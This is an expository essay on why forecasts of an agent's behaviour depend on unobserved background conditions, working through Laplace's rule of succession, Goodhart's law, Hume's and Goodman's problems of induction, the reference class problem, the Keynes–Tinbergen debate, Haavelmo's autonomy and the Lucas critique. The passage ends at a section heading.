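# Predicting agents from past behaviour: when forecasts depend on unobserved background conditions

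## What a forecast from past behaviour takes for granted

Much everyday forecasting assumes that an agent will keep doing what it has done. A bank lends to someone who has always repaid, and a shop orders for December what its customers bought last December. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions based on its aims and beliefs, such as a person, a firm or, arguably, an AI model. The forecaster projects forward a regularity, which is a pattern observed repeatedly in what the agent does. The projection is safe only if the circumstances behind the pattern persist, and the forecaster often cannot tell what those circumstances are, because they never varied while the pattern was forming. The same problem arises in philosophy, economics, psychology and the testing of AI models, usually under different names.

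### The commuter and the rule of succession

Suppose a commuter has taken the same train on 200 of 200 working days. One classical way to estimate how likely she is to take it tomorrow is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put into words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If an event has occurred n times in a row, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will occur next time. For the commuter, this is (200 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 99.5%.

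The formula follows from assuming that every working day is a trial with the same unknown chance p that she takes the train, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally likely before the first day. A run of 200 successes has probability p^200, so after the run each value of p is weighted in proportion to p^200, which favours values near 1. The average of p under these weights is the integral of p^201 divided by the integral of p^200, both from 0 to 1, which is 201/202. If she had taken the train on r of m days, the average would be (r + 1)/(m + 2).

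The rule gives a lower probability for a long stretch of days than for tomorrow alone. By the same reasoning, the chance that she takes the train on every one of the next 200 working days is 201/401, just over one half.

This forecast depends on the even spread over p at the start and on exchangeability, which Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, defines as the condition that the probability of a sequence stays the same however one shuffles its members. This means that the order of the days carries no information. The starting spread matters less as the record grows. Zabell recounts that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that, for exchangeable events, a long enough record brings almost any initial opinion close to the observed frequency. But the forecaster must still judge the days to be exchangeable, because even a thousand more days of the same kind would not show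 that the next day is of that kind too.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose a different commuter took the train on 100 days out of 200, either every other day or on each of the first 100 days and never again. The rule uses only the count, so it gives exactly 50% for the next day in both cases. That is too high for the second record, which suggests that she has stopped taking the train.

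A strike breaks exchangeability because strike days tend to come in runs. On the second morning of a strike, our original commuter has one missed day behind her, and the rule puts her chance of taking the train at 201/203, or 99.0%. A new job across town causes a longer-lasting error. After she has worked at the new office for twenty days without taking the train, the rule still gives 90.5%, and the estimate falls to 50% only after 200 missed days. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule wrongly assumes that the new days and the old ones are interchangeable draws.

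The missing half per cent covers strikes and job changes only by accident. It comes from the number of days and the even starting spread, so it would be the same for a commuter whose employer had announced that the office was closing. Treating it as an allowance for interruptions has some justification when they are brief, scattered and unforeseeable, since those days may well be exchangeable for a forecaster who knows nothing more. It has none when the interruption lasts, or when anyone could have learned of it by asking.

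Laplace recognised that forecasts from past behaviour depend on background conditions, though later critics ridiculed his most famous example. Counting five thousand years of sunrises, he gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again, but added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Zabell reads the first figure as the odds based on repetition alone. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan called such figures minima, which other knowledge might raise. With commuters, other knowledge can just as easily lower the odds. Laplace also wrote that if someone changes the coin at each throw, past throws provide no information about the next one.

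### The general form

The changed coin is an instance of what this subject is about. Call a background condition, B, any circumstance that a regularity depends on and that either did not vary or went unrecorded while the observer was collecting the record. For the commuter, B takes in her job, the timetable, the fare, and perhaps a car that has been off the road since spring. A period or setting in which B stays fixed is a regime. All 200 days fall within one regime, in which B had the value b0, so what they estimate is

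P(action | situation, b0),

the probability that she takes the train on a working morning given that her circumstances are what they were. By themselves they carry no information about P(action | situation, b1), the probability under some other set of circumstances. A forecast for a future day needs both:

P(action | situation) = P(b0) × P(action | situation, b0) + P(b1) × P(action | situation, b1),

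where P(b0) and P(b1) are the chances that the old and the new circumstances hold on that day. (In reality there are many possible b1's, and the sum has as many terms.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance she changes jobs within a year is one in ten, and the chance she would take this train to a new job is one in five. The forecast for a working day a year from now is then 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 92%. Neither the one in ten nor the one in five comes from her travel record. Someone who simply forecasts 99.5% has tacitly set P(b1), the chance that she changes jobs, to zero. This is the stability assumption, the premise that the relevant background conditions will be the same in the predicted case.

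The record gives a little evidence about how often B changes. Two hundred days without a visible break suggest that breaks do not come weekly. But the inference holds only if breaks arrive at a steady rate, which is again an exchangeability assumption, this time about the breaks.

Evidence about b1 has to come from somewhere else. Colleagues who changed jobs may show what people like her do afterwards, or a forecaster may know why she takes the train and reason from that. The best evidence is a record in which B varied and somebody noted its value, because a forecaster can then estimate both probabilities directly. If B varied but nobody recorded it, the record can mislead. For a commuter who cycles in dry weather and takes the train in wet weather, the overall rate of train use, say 70%, is an average of two behaviours. It will look like a stable fact about her, but it will fall in a dry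 summer.

### How background conditions change

Sometimes B drifts, meaning that it changes for reasons other than anyone's forecast about the commuter. Fares rise, children start school, or a line closes for repairs. Drift is the easiest change to allow for, at least in principle, because similar changes have happened before. A forecaster can estimate how often railways strike or how often people in the commuter's trade change employers by taking a base rate from a reference class, which is the set of past cases he judges to be like hers.

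A different problem arises when someone uses the regularity to steer the agent. The railway notices that the 7.42 is full of people who never miss it, concludes that they will pay more, and adds a surcharge. The 200 days all came before the surcharge. The railway changed B because of the forecast, so a base rate from the years before anyone tried to exploit the pattern would be a poor guide.

The people affected may also start to change things that had never changed before. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, illustrate this with a story they treat as possibly legendary, in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed cobras to collect it. Before the reward, a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild, but only because nobody farmed the snakes. That condition was so constant that no official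 would have thought to list it. In the paper's general model, the agent finds a cause that was "unobserved or constant" when the regulator studied the system, and changes it to raise the figure that determines the reward.

A prediction can also change the agent's behaviour when she learns of it, even if nobody is trying to steer her. If the commuter is told that she will be on the 7.42 tomorrow, she may take the bus to prove the forecaster wrong. If someone publishes a forecast that the 7.42 will be packed, she and many others may leave early, and the train may be half empty. A prediction that changes the behaviour it is about, by becoming known or by being acted on, is a reflexive prediction. The surcharge also fits this definition, because the railway was acting on a prediction. Steering and disclosure are still worth distinguishing, because a forecaster who has no power over the agent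 can sometimes remove the effect of disclosure by keeping the prediction private.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, gave the best-known statement of the worry at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, after statistical relations between money and incomes had broken down in several countries. He said, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted in 2018 as *Goodhart's law*, he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Although people cite it as a law, it is a generalisation from a few cases, and "tend to" leaves open how often the collapse occurs.

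Most people know Goodhart's law in another version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, whose essay *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart kept to his own wording, repeating the 1975 sentence in the abstract of an article on inflation in Europe's monetary union (Goodhart, 2006).

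The two versions of Goodhart's law make different claims. The writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the popular one is false as it stands. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure of progress against smallpox after a government makes it the target. Goodhart said that a regularity could collapse, meaning a relation between two things, such as a money aggregate and the level of prices. Someone who changes the first in order to change the second relies on that relation, which depends on conditions that the intervention may disturb. Goodhart was hardly an opponent of targets, since, as Davies adds in a follow-up, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Goodhart advised on the 1989 New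 Zealand law from which modern inflation targeting descends.

Davies goes further and holds that direct measures of inputs and outputs cannot be gamed, which seems too strong. A reader of the follow-up objected that smallpox counts include only detected or reported cases, and that officials could lower the reported number by testing less or by frightening those who report. The objection is sound, but it supports Goodhart's word, "regularity", over Strathern's, "measure", because the pressure again breaks a regularity, the one between infections and reports.

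Goodhart's older wording also suits the prediction of agents better because it covers regularities that are neither measures nor targets. The commuter's habit is one of these, so Strathern's sentence does not apply to it, but Goodhart's does as soon as the railway relies on the habit to set its fares. Goodhart's sentence covers only pressure for control, however, and leaves out drift and cases where a prediction merely becomes known. Some failures now named after him involve no change in conditions. In the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, a measure equals the true quantity plus random noise, so selecting the highest scorers means selecting partly for lucky noise. Last month's hundred most punctual commuters will probably be a little less punctual this month, even if nothing in their lives has changed.

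### What is different about agents

Physical relations also depend on background conditions and can fail when someone intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that a dense field of windmills alters the wind that the plans for the windmills relied on. Unlike the wind, agents have aims and beliefs, and they adjust what they do when circumstances change. This makes them harder to forecast in some respects and easier in one.

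Many more conditions could matter, because anything that bears on the commuter's aims may change what she does, including things that have never affected her journey before, such as a sister's illness or a rival firm's job offer. The conditions need not be real. A false rumour of a strike will keep her off the platform just as a real strike would, so B can change when nothing outside her head has changed.

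The record also does not show her aims. She may take the train because she likes reading on it, because it is cheap, or because her car is waiting for a part. All three explanations fit the 200 days equally well, but they lead to different predictions for the day the car is repaired. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that the same observed behaviour fits several models of the agent that give different predictions under new conditions. Observing more days of the same sort would not show which model is right.

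When conditions change, an agent adjusts in ways that serve the same goal. If the trains stop running, a commuter who usually takes one will take a bus or ask for a lift, and still be at her desk by nine. A forecast of her arrival time would therefore remain accurate even though a forecast of her means of transport would fail. But the forecast of her arrival time also depends on background conditions, and it would fail if she took a new job with later hours.

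So the fact that hidden conditions can spoil a forecast settles rather little. They can always do so in principle, as philosophers since David Hume have pointed out, and yet the commuter really was on the train 200 times. In the formula above, the error that comes from ignoring b1 is

P(b1) × [P(action | situation, b0) − P(action | situation, b1)],

which for the invented job change is about 8 percentage points. The first factor is how likely the conditions are to have changed by the day in question, and the second is how far the behaviour moves when they do. If either is close to zero, the forecaster can ignore the worry and lose almost nothing. How large are they, for real agents and for the forecasts that people actually make?

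## Philosophical arguments about the hidden premise in induction

Any estimate of how often commuters change jobs, or of how they travel afterwards, projects a record of past job changes forward, just as the forecast from 200 train journeys projects past travel. Before asking how large these two factors are, we can ask what justifies relying on any record at all. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that no reasoning justifies it.

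### Hume's argument

Hume published the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and shortened it for his *Enquiry* of 1748. His example was bread, which has nourished us so far and which we therefore expect to nourish us again. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia entry, reconstructs the argument in steps that fit the commuter equally well:

1. The inference from "she has taken the 7.42 on every day observed" to "she will take it tomorrow" presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle.
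2. An argument for the principle must be either demonstrative, using reason alone, or probable, using experience.
3. A demonstrative argument proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction. One can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change, so no demonstrative argument proves the principle.
4. A probable argument would point out that unobserved cases have so far turned out to resemble observed ones. To conclude that they will go on doing so, it has to assume the principle, which makes it circular.
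5. So there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the 200 days to tomorrow.
6. An inference without such a chain is unjustified.

Hume accepted that people make these inferences and attributed them to custom, a habit of mind that he thought might serve us better than reasoning would. Henderson notes that some recent commentators think he stopped at step 5, and that other philosophers reject step 6.

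The rule of succession does not avoid step 3. Its mathematics is demonstrative and its conclusion is only that another journey is probable, but the derivation depends on the premise that the days are exchangeable, which one can also deny without contradiction.

Hume included background conditions in his wording of the principle, writing that "like objects, plac'd in like circumstance, will always produce like effects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that he also thought a single experiment could reveal a cause, provided the experimenter had removed all "foreign and superfluous circumstances". The entry takes this to mean repeating the experiment and changing one factor each time. Someone who only watches the commuter cannot run such experiments, so he has to rely on the stability assumption that tomorrow's circumstances will be like the old ones.

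Bertrand Russell's famous example of the assumption failing concerns an agent. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Norton (2020), in *The Problem of Induction*, quotes Russell's comment that the chicken could have used "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". Presumably the man fed the chicken only while it was worth more alive than dead, and the chicken could not have learned this from being fed, however many times it happened. Hume's argument would not have helped, because it counts equally against expecting to be fed, expecting the sun to rise and expecting a wrung neck to be fatal. It therefore gives no reason to distrust any one forecast more than the others.

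### The same in which respect?

Even if we grant Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past, the forecaster still does not know what to expect, because the future can resemble the past in one respect and differ from it in another. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). According to *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), Goodman thought that Hume's problem had no answer and needed none. His own "new riddle" is the problem of determining which inductions are good.

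Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a time T and green, or not examined before T and blue. Before T, every emerald observed to be green is therefore also grue. One person reasons that all observed emeralds are green, so the next will be green. Another reasons that all observed emeralds are grue, so the next will be grue, which for an emerald first examined after T means blue. Skillful Reasoning's *Goodman’s New Riddle of Induction* explains that the two inferences have exactly the same form, so their form cannot be what makes the first a good one.

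A natural objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time, but a speaker who started with different words could make the same objection to "green". A second invented word, "bleen", applies to things that are blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so for him "green" is the word that mentions a time. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) concludes that what we count as illegitimate seems to depend on where we start.

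Goodman's riddle about emeralds relies on an invented word, "grue", but the same riddle arises for agents in ordinary language. "She takes the 7.42" and "she takes the cheapest way to work" both describe all 200 days. When the railway adds its surcharge and the bus becomes cheaper, the two descriptions give different predictions, and whether she takes the train or the bus, she will have carried on as before under one of them. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that have long been used to make predictions. That rules out "grue", but it does not decide between these descriptions, because people have always predicted one another by both habits and aims. To choose between them, the forecaster has to judge whether her behaviour depends on the fare, which never changed while he was watching.

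### One commuter, two base rates

The commuter herself also fits many descriptions, which makes it hard to correct the forecast with a base rate. The English logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and it is now called the reference class problem, after a term used by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

Suppose that 3% of people who have been with their employer for over ten years change jobs within a year, and that 40% of people whose employer has just been bought by another company do so (both figures are invented). Our commuter has been with her firm for eleven years, and a rival bought it last month. As before, she has a one in five chance of taking this train if she changes jobs. The forecast that she takes it on a working day a year from now is 0.97 × 0.995 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 97%, using the rate for long-serving staff, and 0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.2,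 or about 68%, using the rate for takeovers.

Both base rates are correct, and she belongs to both classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that might be long-serving staff whose firms have just changed hands, but the forecaster may know of only a dozen such people. She also has young children, a mortgage and a rare skill, and each of these facts narrows the class further until she is its only member.

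A forecaster who chooses the takeover class is judging that the ownership of her firm is a background condition that matters more than her length of service. He cannot get this judgement from the base rates. Devanesan (2023) takes a similar view of medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. He thinks the real problem with judging an individual case is deciding which considerations count.

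Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as one for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the rival interpretations also face it, including the subjectivist one, which defines probability as a degree of belief. This seems right for forecasting, because someone who calls the 68% merely his own opinion still arrived at it by considering the takeover.

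Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, though the tools cannot solve it for a single individual. A railway with ten thousand passengers could check whether its forecasts had been right on average among parents, long-serving staff and people whose firms had changed hands. But such checks use past outcomes, so if a new condition affects every passenger at once, good results in all those groups last year do not show that the forecasts will be right this year.

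### Keynes, Tinbergen and the sub-period test

In 1939 two economists argued over the stability assumption as it applied to real data. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had written a study for the League of Nations on what makes investment rise and fall. He used multiple correlation analysis, now usually called multiple regression. The method gives each factor, such as profits or interest rates, a coefficient so that together the factors reproduce the observed movements of investment as closely as possible.

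In *Official Papers*, a review of Tinbergen's book, John Maynard Keynes (1939) objected that the method works only if the economist starts with a complete list of the significant factors and can measure them all. That would exclude any problem in which government policy, invention or "the state of expectation" may matter, and he thought the business cycle was such a problem. He also asked whether Tinbergen's equations were meant to describe the past or to predict the future. For prediction, he thought the most important condition was that the environment should be "uniform and homogeneous over a period of time" in every relevant respect apart from the listed factors.

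Keynes conceded that nobody can be sure past uniformity will last, but said that finding it would at least give "some basis for an inductive argument". He proposed testing for it by breaking the period into sub-periods, applying the method to each, and seeing whether the results are reasonably uniform. Tinbergen's pre-war data covered about forty years. Keynes suspected that coefficients calculated for each decade might differ widely from those for the whole period, and complained that Tinbergen had never checked.

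Tinbergen (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, answered that he had done this, and cited the pages. He agreed that the list must include every relevant factor, but thought this requirement less strict than Keynes supposed, because leaving out irrelevant factors does no harm and outside knowledge can often explain what the equation does not. In his figures for house-building in Stockholm, for example, the largest shortfall came in 1933, when there was a strike.

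Tinbergen claimed only that measured reactions are a guide to the near future if there is no reason to suppose they will have changed. Even a structural change need not invalidate all the equations, because an economist can often say which relation it affects. A new tariff, for example, alters the supply of certain imports but not the relation between their price and how much of them people want to buy.

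That last claim is more doubtful than the rest. If shoppers take the tariff as a sign of more to come, they may stock up, which would change the demand relation too. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo later used the term "autonomy" for a relation's ability to hold when other relations change. The two men hardly disagreed about running the test on sub-periods, though, and the more useful question is how much we can conclude about a regularity that passes it.

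If the test splits 200 days into four blocks of 50, the commuter who never missed a train scores 50 in every block and passes. The commuter who took the train only on the first 100 days scores 50, 50, 0 and 0, which shows the change halfway through that the rule of succession missed.

A
 condition that varied can still go undetected if the data are divided into the wrong blocks. Suppose a commuter cycles in dry weather and takes the train on 70% of days overall. Blocks that follow the seasons might show 90% in winter and 50% in summer, but blocks that each contain the same mixture of wet and dry days would all show about 70%. Chance variation can also hide a small but real change. Even if she took the train with a constant 70% probability, independently each day, the figure for a block of 50 days would typically differ from 70% by six or seven percentage points. Statisticians have developed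 formal tests for such changes, but these also work only if the change left some trace in the data.

A condition that never varied leaves no trace. Let y be investment, x profits, and z some third circumstance that alters how strongly investment responds to profits:

y = a + (b + d × z) × x.

If z stayed at z0 throughout, the data fall on a straight line with slope b + d × z0, both overall and in every sub-period, so the regularity passes the test. But any values of b and d that give the same slope fit equally well, so the data contain no information about d alone. When z moves to z1, the slope changes by d × (z1 − z0), which could be zero or very large.

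Keynes wrote that if an important factor has barely moved, "there may be no clue to what its influence would be" after a sharper change. His example, which Tinbergen himself had pointed out, was the very small coefficient on the interest rate, which might be small only because the rate had hardly varied. In his reply, Tinbergen described the influence of interest rates in the United States as small, then added, "or at least has been small in that country during that period".

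Passing the test still gives the forecaster some evidence. If the commuter's habit held through a fare rise, a change of manager and a hard winter, he has reason to expect it to hold through similar events. He has less reason to expect it to survive a fare rise three times as large. Her employer stayed the same throughout, so he can't learn from the record whether her habit depends on that employer, however many blocks he divides it into.

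### Norton's local facts

Knowledge about the conditions that stayed constant has to come from outside the record. The philosopher of science John Norton holds that all induction depends on outside knowledge in this way. According to his material theory of induction, there are no universal rules such as "some A's are B, so all A's are B". He argues that this rule mostly gives false conclusions when applied mechanically. He quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who warned that someone who sees many animals move their lower jaw might wrongly conclude that all animals do. Sextus believed that the crocodile moves its upper jaw instead. Norton also quotes John Stuart Mill, who wondered why one instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when in other cases thousands are not. Norton answers that it depends on facts about the particular subject.

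On Norton's account, if anything justifies the forecast about the commuter, it is ordinary facts, such as that most jobs continue from one week to the next and that railways rarely withdraw a train without notice, rather than 200 journeys and a formula. Norton also claims that this dissolves Hume's problem, because the circularity arose when a general rule of induction had to justify itself, and on his account there is no such rule.

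The obvious objection is that the facts need support as well. Norton discusses two critics who raised it in 2010. John Worrall argued that the chain of support must stop somewhere and must at some point include a universal claim, which brings back the original problem. Tom Kelly imagined a person who so far knows only particular observations. To justify a first inference beyond them, this person would need a more general fact, and has none.

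Norton concedes that his original 2003 paper had not properly dealt with this. He now replies that an investigator may provisionally adopt the missing fact as a hypothesis, then later either find support for it or give up the inference. Over time, he argues, the results of a science come to form a network in which they support one another. His main example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the early 1860s, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz discussed falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found the same law in each. Such a network contains circles of support, but Norton thinks them harmless, unlike the circle in which a fortune-teller consults his crystal ball about whether crystal balls are reliable (an example he takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon).

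Norton's reply will not satisfy a determined sceptic, who can ask why the whole network should still hold tomorrow. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose view of evidence is close to Norton's, concluded that Hume's sceptical thesis survives. Another limitation matters more for forecasting. The reply depends for its strength on mature sciences, in which hundreds of independent results bear on each claim. Very few beliefs about how a particular person would respond to a new fare or a new employer have that kind of support. The forecaster adopts a provisional hypothesis about that person, never tests it, and relies on it anyway.

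### Does the worry prove too much?

A critic could say that this argument proves too much, because every prediction depends on background conditions. Bread, for example, nourishes only people who can digest it. If dependence on unseen conditions were enough to discredit a forecast, every forecast would be discredited, and the worry would be pointless because nobody could act on it.

The objection is correct about Hume's doubt, but it treats dependence on conditions as something a regularity either has or lacks. It is better treated as a matter of degree, as the philosopher James Woodward does in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000). He calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold as other things change, and the range of changes it survives is its domain of invariance. Invariance is therefore relative to a set of changes, and it comes in degrees. The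 law of gravitation holds whatever the colour of the masses or the level of the Dow Jones index. Even a purely accidental generalisation survives some changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes, they would still have been dimes had Mars been somewhere else.

Woodward's later post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* contrasts two cases that differ greatly in how much they depend on background conditions. A shot through the heart at close range would have killed the victim whatever the weather or the state of his health. A sheet of paper dropped from a tall building lands on a particular spot in the street, but with slightly different wind or traffic it would have landed elsewhere. Forecasts of what people do cover much of the same range. The forecast that the commuter will go home at the end of the day would hold under almost any change of fare,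 employer or timetable, but which seat she takes may depend on whether a school party got on at the previous stop.

Woodward also separates changes in background conditions from interventions on the variables in the relation itself. Falling barometer readings go with storms because a drop in air pressure produces both, and this holds under many background conditions. But if someone fixes the needle at randomly chosen readings, the relation breaks down. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can therefore rely on an untouched barometer, but moving the needle will not prevent a storm. A regularity may be invariant enough for forecasting and still fail when someone tries to use it to control an outcome, which is one way to read the words "for control purposes" in Goodhart's sentence.

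Once invariance is treated as a matter of degree, a specific reason to expect change is clearly different from general scepticism. Someone with a specific reason can name a condition, has evidence that it will be different in the predicted case, and has grounds for thinking that the behaviour depends on it. The takeover of the commuter's firm is such a reason, because it has already happened and 40% of people in her position leave. In the formula for the error, it raises P(b1), the chance that her circumstances will have changed, and there are independent grounds for expecting her to travel differently if they do. Hume's doubt is not about any particular condition, so it gives no reason to adjust the forecast for her but not the one for her neighbour.

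A forecast can be unsafe even when nobody can name a reason against it, as the chicken's was. Not knowing of a specific reason is reassuring only to the extent that somebody has looked for one and would probably have found it, and conditions that have never varied are the easiest to overlook. The best a forecaster can do about these conditions is to ask how often forecasts of the same kind have failed for reasons that nobody had listed beforehand. To estimate this base rate, he has to choose a reference class and look at its history. In one type of case, however, he can use theory to identify in advance which condition to watch. When a government changes the rules under which people have been making their choices, it gives them a reason to choose differently.

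## Economic theory: why behaviour changes when the rules change

In 1938, a year before Keynes published his review, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum on Tinbergen's work for a League of Nations conference. Hendry and Morgan (1995) later printed it under the title *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought the work might be the most important recent advance in the study of business cycles. But he complained that Tinbergen had more or less assumed that equations fitted to statistics are of the same kind as the relations in economic theory. Frisch doubted this, because an equation can fit the statistics closely and still depend on arrangements elsewhere in the economy that a government might change.

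### Autonomy

Such an equation lacks autonomy, a term that Haavelmo took from Frisch and explained in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests the car on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the top speed. That relation is all he needs to drive at a chosen speed on that road. But it will fail if the road turns uphill or part of the engine wears out, and he can't use it to predict the new speed because it doesn't describe how the engine works. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are far more autonomous, since each describes one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

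Haavelmo imagined all the structures an economy might have, and defined a relation as more autonomous the more of them it holds in. A relation derived from several others holds only when all of them do, so it is usually less autonomous than any of them and never more.

One of his examples already concerned a change of policy. In it, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and a higher interest rate holds prices down by discouraging borrowing. The banks protect their reserves by raising the interest rate whenever lending exceeds deposits and lowering it whenever lending falls short. While they keep to this practice, interest rates and prices rise and fall together. Someone who knew only the record of rates and prices might conclude that raising interest rates raises prices. But if the banks abandoned the practice and raised rates in order to raise prices, they would push prices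 down.

An equation's form doesn't show how autonomous it is. *Causality in Macroeconomics* (Hungnes, 2002) recounts that Haavelmo thought finding autonomous relations took intuition and factual knowledge, and called it an art. Frisch recommended experiments, or interviews where experiments are impossible. In an interview, the commuter could tell the forecaster that she takes the train because her car is waiting for a part. But Haavelmo saw a weakness in such answers, because someone who has carried out a plan is in a new position and may feel differently than she expected.

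Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much the factor contributed to the variation in a particular data set. The slope of the road has a large potential influence on the car's speed but no factual influence in tests on flat road. Likewise, a background condition that never varied has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. Haavelmo observed that economists often find their data simpler than they expected from theory, and drop the variables that seem to have no effect. When the simple relation later stops holding, the dropped variables might have explained why.

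### The Lucas critique

In American football, it is easy to see that a team's regular behaviour depends on the rules. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it is still far short on the last one, it usually punts, kicking the ball far downfield to the other side. *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1980) describes a team that punts on nearly every fourth down in its own end of the field, whatever the opponent. A forecaster who knows nothing about football can safely predict that it will do so again next week. But if the league allowed six downs, nobody familiar with the game would expect a punt on the fourth. Someone who understood why teams punt could also predict what they would do instead, which is presumably to wait until the sixth.

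In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas made this into a general argument about economic policy. He reasoned that the equations in an econometric model describe decision rules, or how people choose what to do given what they know. A person's best rule depends on the behaviour of prices, taxes and other things she must forecast. A change in policy changes that behaviour, so it will change the equations too.

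An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. One reason might be that employers and workers agree wages in advance, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more people.

Suppose that for many years everyone has expected 2% inflation. Actual inflation has varied around that figure, and the data show

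unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

This is a simple version of the Phillips curve, the historical association between low unemployment and high inflation. An economist who checks it decade by decade, as Keynes proposed, will find the same line in each. Based on that line, the government could apparently get 3% unemployment by accepting 6% inflation.

Inflation of 6% does lower unemployment to 3% in the first year, because people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 5%, and the line relating it to inflation becomes 8 − 0.5 × inflation. To get unemployment down to 3% again, the government must produce inflation four points higher than people expect, which now means 10%. If people always come to expect the latest rate, the next step is 14%.

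Expected inflation is the background condition here. It never varied, and nobody recorded it because it existed only in people's heads, so nobody could tell from the data that the 6 in the fitted equation was 5 plus half of expected inflation. As with the railway's surcharge, past base rates would have been little help, because the government changed the condition by acting on the relation.

Lucas's own example concerns output instead of unemployment, and in it the slope of the line can change as well. Each seller sees the price of his own product rise, but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. Only in the first case should he produce more. Lucas assumes that sellers divide a surprise between the two explanations in the statistically best way. The share that they attribute to their own product is

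τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, they attribute 80% of the surprise to their own product and raise output accordingly. If erratic policy raises σ² to 16, the share falls to 20%, and the same surprise has only a quarter of its former effect on output. How erratic policy has been is therefore a second background condition.

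Using longer data and a more elaborate equation might not reveal the problem. If inflation tends to persist from one year to the next, adding last year's inflation to the equation will improve its fit. The coefficients will also appear to show that lasting inflation raises output permanently, although in Lucas's model it does not, because people come to expect the inflation.

Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) objects that Lucas built the example to exclude every kind of disequilibrium except one caused by a single gap in what people know. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion that inflation cannot raise output once people expect it, because an economy with other frictions might respond differently. But the relation between output and inflation could still shift when policy changed, which is all the syllogism requires.

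### A temporary tax credit

Lucas's investment example shows that a policy can also have more effect than past data suggest. The policy is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Lucas criticised a study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson for treating tax changes as permanent, although governments often introduce such credits to encourage investment during a slump and withdraw them afterwards.

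Suppose a firm buys a machine for 100, financed at 14% a year, and the machine wears out at 15% a year (the rates are those Lucas used). A year's use costs the firm 114, including financing, minus the 85 the machine is still worth, or 29. A permanent tax credit of 10% lowers the purchase price to 90, but it also lowers the used machine's value, since a buyer could get a new one with the credit. A year's use then costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9. If the credit lasts only one year, the machine is worth the full 85 afterwards and the cost is 102.6 − 85 = 17.6. That saves the firm 11.4, so its incentive to buy now is about four times as strong as under the permanent credit.

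Lucas also considered firms that learn the pattern of tax credits. If credits come and go, a firm will be slower to buy in years without one, because a new credit would reduce the value of what it had just bought. For credits that last a year and return after an average of five, he calculated that desired capital would swing about 4.5 times as much as it would for a permanent credit. He thought the figure would be somewhat lower if firms took longer than a year to adjust. Even so, an estimate from tax changes that firms believed to be permanent would badly understate the effect of one they knew to be temporary.

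### What the critique leaves alone

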